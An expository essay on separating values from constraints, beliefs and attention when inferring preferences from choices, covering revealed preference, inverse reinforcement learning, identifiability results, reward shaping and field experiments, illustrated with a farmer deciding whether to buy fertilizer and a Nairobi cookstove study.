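# Separating values from constraints and beliefs when inferring preferences from behavior

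## Why the same choice can express different values

Inferring preferences from behavior means working out what people want by watching what they do. Economists do it to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price, and to judge whether the change would leave them better off. Researchers in artificial intelligence do it so that a machine can act on human wishes that nobody has managed to write down. Both face the difficulty that a choice depends not only on what a person values, but also on how much cash they have, how much harm a bad outcome would do, what they believe, and which options came to mind. An observer who ignores these other factors will mistake their effects for values.

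A hypothetical farmer is deciding at planting time whether to buy fertilizer, which costs 20. It adds 60 to the value of the harvest in a good year and nothing in a bad year, and the two are equally likely. The average return is therefore 30, a gain of 10 after the cost, but the farmer does not buy it. An observer who knows only these figures, and who assumes that people choose what they value most, has to conclude that the farmer dislikes something about fertilizer (the smell, the work, chemicals on the land) and that avoiding it is worth at least 10 to the farmer.

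Another possible explanation is that the farmer had only 15 in cash at planting and nobody to borrow the other 5 from, and so could not buy. A limit on which actions are open to a person is a constraint. This one is a liquidity constraint, meaning that the farmer could afford the purchase over time but lacks the cash or credit to pay for it now.

Or the farmer has the 20, but the household has so little to spare that a bad year after buying would mean hunger. Risk exposure is how much a person's consumption would fall if things went badly. It is easy to confuse with risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain outcomes, but only risk aversion is part of a person's values. A neighbor with the same risk aversion but a full granary might buy readily.

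Or the farmer thinks a good year has a chance of only 1 in 4, and so expects fertilizer to return 15 on average, a net loss of 5. Anyone who puts the chance below 1 in 3 would expect to lose money by buying, however much they would like the bigger harvest. A belief is the probability a person gives to each result of an action, correct or not. This farmer's belief is wrong, but that isn't evidence about what the farmer wants.

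The farmer may also never have considered fertilizer. The options a person thinks about when choosing are called the consideration set, and the person has not judged options outside it to be good or bad.

Values here are how a person ranks outcomes, apart from what the person can afford, knows or notices. A farmer might not use fertilizer because they dislike it, have too little cash or stored food, have seen a gloomy forecast, or haven't thought of it. Only the dislike is a fact about the farmer's values. In the other cases, the farmer could want the extra harvest as much as anyone.

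In real cases, several explanations can hold at once. *Agricultural Technology in Africa* (Suri, Udry and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on why African farmers use so little fertilizer and irrigation, and finds no single constraint that accounts for it. Credit, savings, insurance, knowledge and access to markets all seem to play some part. The review also stresses that returns vary a great deal with soil, weather and distance to market, and that imported fertilizer is expensive, so using it is unprofitable on some fields. The invented example rules out this possibility by assumption. A farmer who refuses fertilizer on such a field is right, and an observer who thinks it would be profitable there is using the wrong figures.

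A change in behavior doesn't settle the matter by itself either. Suppose a shop halves the price to 10. The farmer with 15 in cash can now pay. The farmer who expects a return of 15 now sees a profit and buys. The farmer whose dislike of fertilizer is worth 12 also buys, since the average gain has risen to 20. An observer who already assumed a farmer disliked fertilizer will think the discount has confirmed it. A loan of 5, repaid at harvest, would be more informative because it would change the choice only of the farmer who is short of cash.

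### Revealed preference

The idea that choices reveal preferences has a long history in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices alone, without utility, which nobody knew how to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the work that followed. Houthakker showed in 1950 that further consistency conditions on choices would reproduce everything the older theory implied about demand. Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. The effort to do without utility thus produced tools for calculating it, which economists now use to extend patterns in observed choices to new situations.

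The basic inference is that someone who takes A when B was affordable prefers A to B. An economist who knows that the farmer had 15 in cash will draw no conclusion about the farmer's preference for fertilizer, so the theory can handle constraints that the observer knows about. It handles beliefs less well. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next.

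Some economists and philosophers reply that a preference, in the economic sense, is just a pattern in choices. If the farmer does not buy, the farmer prefers not to buy, and there is no further fact about the preference to get wrong. Their best argument is that choices are the main evidence economists have, so every step beyond them adds a chance of error. Beck answers that a safer inference is of little use if the result cannot support explanations or predictions, which also require knowing the farmer's beliefs. This seems right even for someone with no interest in the farmer's mind, because predicting how the pattern will change when the farmer gets a loan or a better forecast requires knowing what produced it.

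### The minimum formal language

Economists and AI researchers write the problem down in almost the same way, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show in a survey of both fields. A state *s* is the situation at some moment: for the farmer, the season, the cash in hand and the food in store. An action *a* is something the person can do in that state, such as buying or not buying. The reward function *r(s, a)* gives a number to each state and action and represents the person's values. The term *p(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. Together they fix how good an action is, all things considered:

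*Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)*

The sum runs over the possible next states, and *V(s′)* is the value of being in state *s′* and choosing well from then on. If the farmer's reward is simply money and *β* is 1, buying beats not buying by 10. (If *β* is below two thirds, buying loses, so impatience alone could also explain the refusal.)

The rival explanations now correspond to different parts of the formula. Dislike of fertilizer changes *r*. A shortage of cash removes buying from the actions available in state *s*, while inattention removes it from the actions the farmer considers. A pessimistic farmer uses a *p* of 1 in 4 for a good year. For the farmer at risk of hunger, a bad year after buying leads to a state with a very low *V*.

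What an observer sees is the policy, *π(a | s)*, the probability with which the person takes each action in each state. People in the same state do not always do the same thing, and both fields usually allow for this with the softmax rule:

*π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)*

Here the sum runs over all the available actions *a′*. Better options are chosen more often, but not always, and *σ* sets how noisy the choice is. When buying is better by 10 and *σ* is 10, the farmer buys 73% of the time; when *σ* is 5, the farmer buys 88% of the time. As *σ* approaches zero, the farmer almost always picks the better option, and as *σ* grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields interpret this noise differently. Economists assume that the person always picks the best option, given factors the observer cannot see, while some AI methods treat the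 same randomness as error.

Under either explanation, softmax noise can explain an occasional lapse but not a persistent one. Suppose that buying really is better by 10 and *σ* is 10. The chance that the farmer refuses five years in a row is then about 1 in 700. Even if the noise were so high that each choice was a coin toss, the chance would be only 1 in 32. But a farmer who is short of cash every spring refuses every time. A procedure that allows only for noise will lower its estimate of *r* to fit the five refusals, and each further year of data will increase its confidence in the lower estimate.

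### What the two fields try to recover

In structural estimation, economists fit an explicit model of values, beliefs and constraints to data on choices. They try to recover the *r*, *p* and *β* that generated the policy, because those should stay the same when the rules change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences over cars under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. These results depend on the model having recovered preferences rather than habits that the old tax produced.

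Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed actions, usually so that a machine can learn to act on it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers are a favorable case for this method because most of them know their roads and few are too poor to take a different route.

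Both methods assume that people do roughly the best they can, as they see it. Economists often add rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs equal the true probabilities. For the farmer who thinks a good year has a 1 in 4 chance, a model with this assumption uses the true probability of 1 in 2 instead. That leaves the reward function as the obvious way to explain the farmer's refusal.

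AI researchers have begun to challenge their own version of the assumption. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that people are often still learning what is good for them while a machine observes their choices. A film viewer, for example, may try a range of genres before settling on thrillers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) criticizes standard inverse reinforcement learning for treating people's attention as unlimited. The paper also explains that the assumption of near-optimal choice persists, although it is false in basic ways, because it leads to algorithms that scale up and predictions that generalize.

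### Predicting people without understanding them

A model can get values wrong and still predict behavior very well. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) imagines a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks the milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner ends up half wishing it gone.

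The problem here is self-control rather than cash or belief, but it has the same structure as the farmer's case. The designers want to know a mental state but have data only on behavior, which the four researchers call an inversion problem. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert an echo's return time into a distance, and the designers likewise need a theory of how mental states produce behavior. They can use more data to better predict what people will do, but they can't get that theory from data alone.

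Steinhardt and Evans gave an early warning of this kind about inverse reinforcement learning, in a post that the AI Alignment Forum later included in its series on value learning. They discuss misspecification, a mismatch between how a model assumes people choose and how they actually choose. An observer can be wrong about which actions a person could take, what the person knew, or what long-term plan the person was following. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a system that assumes the person knew will infer that they like walking.

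Their example about plans shows why checking predictions does not catch the mistake. A person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person loves boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the goal correctly but gets some detail of the plan slightly wrong may well score lower, so choosing between them by accuracy would pick the wrong account of the person's values.

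In a small simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and puts it off until the last day. After six days of observations, a model that allowed only for softmax noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the work. A model that also allowed for procrastination never assigned that a high probability. Both models were given the same observations, but only the second had the right explanation among its candidates.

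*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that had seen a person's past choices with agents that had the person's own description of their preferences. The agents with past choices predicted more of the person's later choices, and a couple of well-chosen questions were enough to match the average performance of the description. The paper concludes that people communicate their preferences better by choosing than by describing them. But it measured how often predictions matched choices, and a farmer's past refusals would also predict the next refusal very well, whether they came from values, constraints or beliefs.

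### What goes wrong when a system acts on the mistake

The mistake leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Steinhardt and Evans note that a system that attributed the 99 days to enjoyment will predict that the person continues the boring task even after a shortcut to the goal opens up. Likewise, a system that has learned that the farmer dislikes fertilizer will predict a refusal in the year the farmer has 100 in cash. These errors matter because economists infer values in order to predict behavior under new conditions.

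Misreading a choice also does damage when circumstances stay the same, because a system that acts on its estimate influences the behavior it later learns from. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who has a chatbot do her homework. She wants to learn the subject, but other commitments get in the way. An assistant that follows her past behavior will do her homework again, and she will learn less.

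Kleinberg and Mullainathan report cases in which this causes social harm. An audit by Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, although users valued the posts equally when asked directly. The feed had learned from quick, half-automatic clicks. Developers usually use doctors' judgments to train software that detects knee problems, and doctors are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients.

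Poverty and ignorance can enter the loop in the same way. Suppose a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value and acts on it, advises farmers and arranges loans for what they seem to want. After this farmer has refused fertilizer five times, the system stops mentioning it to him or her and arranges no loan for it. Next spring the farmer again has 15 in cash and doesn't buy fertilizer, and the system records a sixth refusal.

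## Working out what the data can identify

An observer who has seen the farmer refuse fertilizer six times could watch sixty more refusals without learning the reason. So before estimating anything, it is worth asking whether unlimited, accurately recorded data could separate the explanations. Data identify a quantity if only one value would fit in that ideal case; if several would fit, a larger sample won't show which is correct.

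### Many explanations for one policy

Rawat and Rust write the policy as *π = f(β, r, p)*, a function of the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. An observer who wants to know someone's values has to infer these inputs from the policy. This requires further assumptions, because many different combinations of inputs produce the same policy.

The softmax rule shows where the information runs out. Rearranged, it gives:

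*Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = σ log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s))*

Choices therefore reveal how much better one action is than another, but not what makes it better. Suppose that a farmer with plenty of cash buys fertilizer in 27% of springs, and that *σ* is 10. For this farmer, buying must be worse than not buying by 10. Let *q* be the probability that the farmer assigns to a good year, and *d* the strength of the farmer's dislike of fertilizer. With *β* at 1, the observer learns only that 60*q* − 20 − *d* = −10. A farmer with the correct belief, 1 in 2, must have a dislike worth 20. With a belief of 1 in 4, the dislike is worth 5, and with a belief of 1 in 6 it is zero. These three farmers behave identically, so the observer could not tell them apart even with a century of records.

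Larger problems leave even more unknowns undetermined. With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy supplies one free number per state, or 10 in all. The model has 20 rewards, one for each pair of state and action. Each pair also has 10 transition probabilities, of which 9 are free because they sum to 1, which adds 180 unknowns. The discount factor brings the total to 201. (Rawat and Rust's formula counts slightly differently and gives 211.) Even an observer who knew the discount factor and every transition probability would have to infer 20 rewards from 10 numbers.

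Economists and AI researchers each proved versions of this result. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices alone do not identify the models economists use, and that the discount factor cannot be separated from current rewards. Ng and Russell made the same point in their founding paper on inverse reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule breaks ties to produce a unique answer, but it adds no evidence about the person.

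A perfect fit is also easy to get. If rewards are measured in units of *σ* and the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of its observed probability, *r(s, a) = log π(a | s)*, then the value of every state is zero. The future therefore drops out of the calculation, and the softmax rule returns exactly the observed probabilities. For a farmer who buys in 73% of years, the estimated rewards are −0.3 for buying and −1.3 for not buying. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the farmer enjoys paying 20 at planting and gets nothing from the harvest. For a farmer who never buys, perhaps for lack of cash, the estimated reward for buying is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

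In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe the full set of reward functions to which this estimate belongs. They assume softmax choice and an observer who knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces those values and the observed policy. This leaves one free number per state, which accounts for the 10 missing numbers in the count above. The logarithm estimate sets all 10 to zero, which amounts to assuming that the person is short-sighted. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods make this assumption tacitly.

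### Rewards that match until something changes

It is possible to move between members of this family by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Pick any function *h* that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward function with:

*r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)*

Under the new rewards, the person gets a bonus for heading toward a state and loses it on arrival. The value of every action in state *s* changes by the same amount, −*h(s)*, so the differences in value between actions stay the same.

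For example, suppose a neighbor has cash and stored food, knows the true odds and cares only about money. Let *h* be 40 for the state of having the extra harvest and 0 for every other state. The reward for buying rises from −20 to 0, because buying leads to the extra harvest half the time, and the reward for the extra harvest falls from 60 to 20. The table compares the two reward functions, with *β* at 1 and *σ* at 10.

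| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −20 | 0 |
| Reward for the extra harvest | 60 | 20 |
| Gain from buying when a good year has a chance of 1 in 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the neighbor buys | 73% | 73% |
| Gain from buying when a good year has a chance of 1 in 4 | −5 | 5 |
| Chance that the neighbor buys | 38% | 62% |

As long as good years come 1 time in 2, the neighbor's choices can't distinguish between the two columns. If the climate turns drier and good years come only 1 time in 4, the neighbor will usually stop buying if the original rewards are right and keep buying if the shaped ones are.

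The shaped rewards give the wrong prediction because the 0 for buying is an average under the old odds. The reward is 20 if a good year follows and −20 if a bad one does. An observer who knew both numbers could average them under the new odds and correctly predict −5. But choices made under the old odds depend only on the average. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate source of ambiguity, in which rewards can shift freely between the possible results of an action as long as their average under the current odds stays the same.

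### Preferring the simplest explanation

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including skill, bias and false beliefs. In their setup, the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, and has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

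Any reward function is compatible with the observed behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Observing behavior in new environments does not narrow the possibilities, since the planner can be chosen to fit that behavior too. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine relying on such data does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

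Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Anyone who has such a program can get the policy from it with a few extra lines, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as that:

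- The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. A sensible account, in which the farmer wants a bigger harvest but underrates the chance of a good year, can't be much shorter than these. Reversing the farmer's goal gives another account of almost the same length, in which the farmer wants a smaller harvest and reliably acts against that wish.

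Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. They argue, plausibly, that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a short rule that settles it. The theorem also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. It therefore needs a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition.

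The theorem also concerns behavior alone. In one example from the paper, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both accounts. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what each variable stood for could read the code to find out which was true.

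The theorem is only a partial obstacle in the farmer's case, because cash is part of the environment and an observer can count it. Beliefs, attention and bias, however, belong to the planner, and separating them from values requires some assumption that did not come from watching choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must already share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. Asking the farmer about the chance of a good year provides another kind of evidence, but using the answer still requires assuming that the farmer acts on it.

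### What a unique answer costs

The most common way to get a unique answer is to assume that one action has a known reward in every state. With 10 states, this supplies the 10 missing numbers. Rawat and Rust call such an action an anchor, and they describe a case where the assumption is believable. Lee and colleagues studied readers of fiction sold in episodes. These readers can stop at any point and get nothing more from the story if they do, so setting the reward for stopping to zero seems fair.

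Not buying fertilizer is a poor anchor for the farmer, because the farmer then has 20 to spend on something else. Two households might each value the extra harvest from a single season at 30 on average. Keeping the 20 is worth 20 to the well-off household, but 45 to a hungry one that would spend it on food. If the observer assumes it is worth 20 to both, they will infer from the hungry household's refusals that it values the extra harvest at only 5, and so mistake hunger for a lack of interest in fertilizer.

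Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how such an error spreads through a model of firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers cannot separate a firm's entry cost, its yearly fixed cost and the scrap value it recovers on leaving by observing its choices, so they usually set one of the three to zero. Setting the fixed cost to zero makes staying in business look too profitable, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value must be too high to match the data. The model then exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. If researchers set the scrap value to zero instead, the predicted effect can even have the wrong sign.

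Another option is to assume that the observer knows people's beliefs, as models with rational expectations do. An observer can also assume the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues, in a study of professional tennis players cited by Rawat and Rust, assume that a server cares only about winning the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can infer from the direction of serves how likely each player thinks each kind of serve is to succeed. For the farmer who buys 27% of the time, assuming correct beliefs implies a dislike worth 20, while assuming the farmer cares only about money implies a belief of 1 in 6. The data fit both explanations, so they can't settle which assumption is right. Winning is a reasonable guess at what a professional server wants, but a farmer's goals are harder to know in advance.

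Someone's correct beliefs about familiar situations may not determine what they believe about new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' health and blood pressure. Two different models of cause and effect fit everything it has seen. If patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80% under one model, compared with 80% and 40% under the other. An observer who knows what the system wants, and knows that it was right about every treatment so far, still cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

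Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward function. A formula with a few parameters leaves fewer unknowns than a separate number for every state and action, but even a slightly wrong formula can seriously distort the results. Weaker restrictions are safer but give less precise answers. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, apply one to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They assume only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, and fix no action's reward in advance. For farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, they find that the discount factor lies between 0.681 and 0.848, whereas most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. The difference affects judgments about values. At 0.681, the average gain from fertilizer in the invented example shrinks from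 10 units to less than half a unit, so a very small dislike would be enough to explain a refusal.

### Watching the same person in two environments

Cao and colleagues use more data to narrow down the reward function. They consider two people who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward, which never affects a choice.

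The drier climate does this for the neighbor. Let *b* be the reward for buying rather than not buying, and *g* the reward for the extra harvest. When good years come half the time, the neighbor buys 73% of the time, so *b* + *g*/2 = 10. When they come a quarter of the time, the neighbor buys 38% of the time, so *b* + *g*/4 = −5. Only *b* = −20 and *g* = 60 satisfy both equations, which rules out the shaped rewards.

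The method fails if the two environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition: the ambiguity remains if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce identical results. Even when the environments differ enough to avoid this, a small difference makes the estimate of *g* sensitive to sampling error. If sampling error shifts the estimated gain from buying in one environment by 1, the estimate of *g* moves by 4 when the odds are 50% and 25%, but by 50 when they are 50% and 48%.

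Some values can't be inferred from behavior, no matter how many environments we observe. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to several people, but proves that it can fail when part of the state changes independently of what anyone does. For instance, the farmer may love rain for its own sake, but no choice will reveal this preference because nothing the farmer does brings rain.

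The theorem also requires that the person's values stay the same and that the observer knows the person's beliefs in both places. If the neighbor has not noticed the drier climate, they will still expect a good year half the time and keep buying 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that the neighbor knows the new odds will solve *b* + *g*/2 = 10 and *b* + *g*/4 = 10. The observer will get *b* = 10 and *g* = 0, and conclude that the neighbor likes buying fertilizer and does not care about the harvest.

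### Predictions that don't need a unique answer

Skalse and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward functions that fit the data equally well would also lead to the same result in the intended use. If they would, the ambiguity does no harm, and the observer can use any of them. The original and shaped rewards predict the neighbor's purchases equally well under the old odds, but to predict purchases in a drier climate, the observer needs to know which reward is right.

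Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show which predictions about changed conditions hold in this way. The observer can safely predict the effect of adding a known amount to the reward for an action. If the farmer who buys 27% of the time gets a sure rebate of 5 at harvest, the disadvantage of buying falls from 10 to 5, and the farmer will buy 38% of the time. The observer can predict this without knowing whether pessimism or dislike was responsible. In this case the observer can also calculate how much better off the rebate makes the farmer, although in general a correct prediction of behavior is not enough to calculate a gain in welfare.

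Predicting how people will respond to a proportional change is usually unsafe. Suppose that a new product halves whatever people dislike about fertilizer. This removes the disadvantage of buying if the farmer's dislike is worth 20, but changes nothing if the farmer is a pessimist with no dislike. Predictions about behavior under new transition probabilities usually fail as well, as they did for the drier climate.

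Kalouptsidi and colleagues found both kinds of prediction in data on American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had assumed that some of the costs of switching land between uses were zero. The researchers used land prices as evidence of the value of owning a field, and this evidence contradicted Scott's assumption. The original and corrected models agreed on how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertilizer.

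The observer can generally still predict choices after an option is removed, if everything else stays the same. The observer can predict choices with a new option only if its reward and consequences are a suitable mixture of those of existing options. This is a problem for anyone studying constraints, because a loan gives the farmer with 15 in cash an option that the farmer has never had, and the observer can't tell from past refusals whether the farmer would use it.

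When the data allow several predictions, an observer can still report their range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating such ranges and narrowing them with mild assumptions. In the 27% case, an observer who assumes only that the farmer's belief lies between 1 in 6 and 1 in 2 can say that the dislike is worth between 0 and 20. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than choosing a single number from it.

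### Testing the explanations for the farmer's refusal

An experiment can create the second environment on purpose. Suppose that an experimenter can make the farmer four offers:

- a loan of 5, which the farmer repays at harvest
- weather insurance that pays 30 after a bad year and costs 15, with all payments at harvest
- a forecast, from a source the farmer trusts, that a good year has a chance of 1 in 2
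- a reminder that the shop sells fertilizer

The first three offers do not mention fertilizer. Each row of the table shows which of them would lead the farmer to buy it if the obstacle in that row were the only one.

| Why the farmer does not buy | Loan | Insurance | Forecast | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a dislike of fertilizer worth 12 | No | No | No | No |
| Has only 15 in cash | Yes | No | No | No |
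| Would go hungry after losing 20 in a bad year | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks a good year has a chance of 1 in 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Has not thought of fertilizer | No | No | No | Yes |

The pattern is this clear only because of how the offers work. If the experimenter advertised the loan as a way to buy fertilizer, the offer would also be a reminder to buy it. If the insurance came only with a purchase of fertilizer, it would attract the pessimist, who thinks bad years are common and so finds the insurance cheap. The pessimist expects to lose 5 on average from fertilizer alone but to gain 2.5 from the two together.

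Dislike is the only explanation in the table that predicts a refusal every time, so the experimenter has to infer it by elimination. But a farmer with two obstacles will also refuse every time if the offers come one at a time. Suppose the farmer has 15 in cash and thinks the chance of a good year is 1 in 4. With only a loan, the farmer can afford fertilizer but still thinks it is a bad deal. The forecast alone makes fertilizer look worthwhile, but the farmer can't afford it. The farmer buys only when offered the loan and the forecast together.

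The experimenter therefore has to cross the offers, which means deciding at random, and separately for each offer, whether a farmer gets it. With four offers this produces 16 groups, from farmers who get nothing to farmers who get everything. Suppose that in a large district 60% of farmers dislike fertilizer, and the other 40% are both short of cash and pessimistic. If each farmer got only one offer, none of the offers would have any effect, and it would look as if everyone disliked fertilizer. In a crossed experiment, 40% of the farmers who got both the loan and the forecast would buy it.

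An experimenter with too few farmers for sixteen groups can at least include one group that gets all four offers, because refusals in that group are the best evidence of dislike. They are still not proof, since the offers remove only the obstacles the experimenter thought of. A farmer who suspects the shop of selling diluted fertilizer would refuse even with all four offers, and the experimenter would record the suspicion as dislike.

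## Telling a lack of cash from a lack of interest

A lack of cash may stop the farmer from buying fertilizer. It is the easiest such obstacle for an experimenter to remove, because someone can lend the money. An observer who ignores the shortage will mistake it for a dislike of fertilizer, and one can calculate how strong that dislike will seem.

The hungry household values the extra harvest at 30 on average, but it could spend the 20 that fertilizer costs on food worth 45. If each unit spent on food does the same amount of good, a loan of one more unit at planting would buy food worth 2.25. The household would repay 1 at harvest and end up 1.25 better off. This 1.25 is the shadow price of the borrowing limit, which is how much better off a person would be if a binding constraint were loosened by one unit. Fertilizer uses 20 units of cash, so at 1.25 each the shortage adds 25 to its cost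 and turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 15. An observer who thinks the household can borrow freely will have to attribute to it a dislike of fertilizer worth 25 to explain the same choices.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a general version of this. Someone who faces a limit on the average of some cost over time, such as spending, behaves exactly like someone with no limit whose reward for each action is lower by the action's cost times the shadow price. The proof requires that some policy satisfy the limit with room to spare, and that the person's choices contain softmax noise, or a similar kind that leaves only one best policy. In the extreme case of a farmer who has 15 and can never pay 20, the apparent dislike is again infinite.

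Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2 and *σ* equal to 1. A person who is free to choose takes the better action 88% of the time. If a rule caps the probability of that action at 3/4, the person takes it exactly 3/4 of the time. An observer who does not know about the rule then calculates a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2. The missing 0.9 is the shadow price of the cap.

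An observer who knows about the cap avoids this mistake but can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1. Anyone with a gap that large would take the better action at least 3/4 of the time without the cap, so with it, a person with a gap of 2 and a person with a gap of 20 behave identically.

The reduced reward predicts behavior correctly while the cap stays the same. If the cap is removed, it still predicts 75%, but the true figure is 88%. The shadow price depends on the person's circumstances, so no single reduced reward is right for every cap. The shadow price would be 2 with a cap of 50% and zero with any cap above 88%.

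Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how well a wrong reward can fit. They simulated an agent moving around a grid of 36 cells, with limits on the time it could spend in two regions, and then inferred its rewards from its behavior. A method that ignored the limits but could give every cell its own reward reproduced the behavior closely, with an error of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers removed the limits, its error rose to 0.28, about thirty times as much. A method that took the limits into account had an error of 0.02 in the same test. So it helps a great deal to know the limits, and with a person's cash an observer can often just ask. (Some algorithms try to infer unknown limits from behavior instead.)

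### What people in Nairobi would pay for a stove

Willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would buy something, has the same weakness. A household with plenty of cash would pay up to 30 for the fertilizer. The hungry household would pay only about 13, because 13 spent on food does as much good as the extra harvest. If it could pay at harvest, it too would pay up to 30. Offering later payment can therefore test whether a low willingness to pay reflects a lack of cash.

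Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, ran this test in four of the poorest areas of Nairobi. They enrolled 1,018 people, nearly all women, who cooked on a traditional charcoal stove. A better-insulated stove called the Jikokoa cost $40 in the shops, burned the same charcoal and required no change in how people cooked. Unfamiliarity and taste were unlikely reasons for not owning one, since more than 98% of the participants had heard of the stove and all but three thought that food cooked on it would taste as good or better. When 153 people in a pilot explained why they had not bought one, they overwhelmingly cited affordability.

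To measure willingness to pay, the researchers sealed a random price in an envelope for each participant. A field officer asked whether the participant would buy the stove at one price, then tried higher or lower prices depending on the answers until they found the most the participant would pay. Then they opened the envelope. If the hidden price was at or below that limit, the participant bought the stove at the hidden price. Otherwise there was no sale. Participants had no reason to bargain, since the limit they named did not affect the price. Misstating it could only make them miss a purchase they wanted or commit them to paying more than the stove was worth to them.

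The envelopes also let the researchers measure the stove's effect, because chance decided who got one among people who named the same limit. The stove cut spending on charcoal by 39%, or $2.28 a week. It also cut the weight of the ash that participants collected in buckets by 38%, so people were not just reporting savings to please the researchers. Over the two years of the stove's warranty, the savings come to $237, about two months' income for the average participant. Yet people who had to pay at once were willing to pay only $12 on average.

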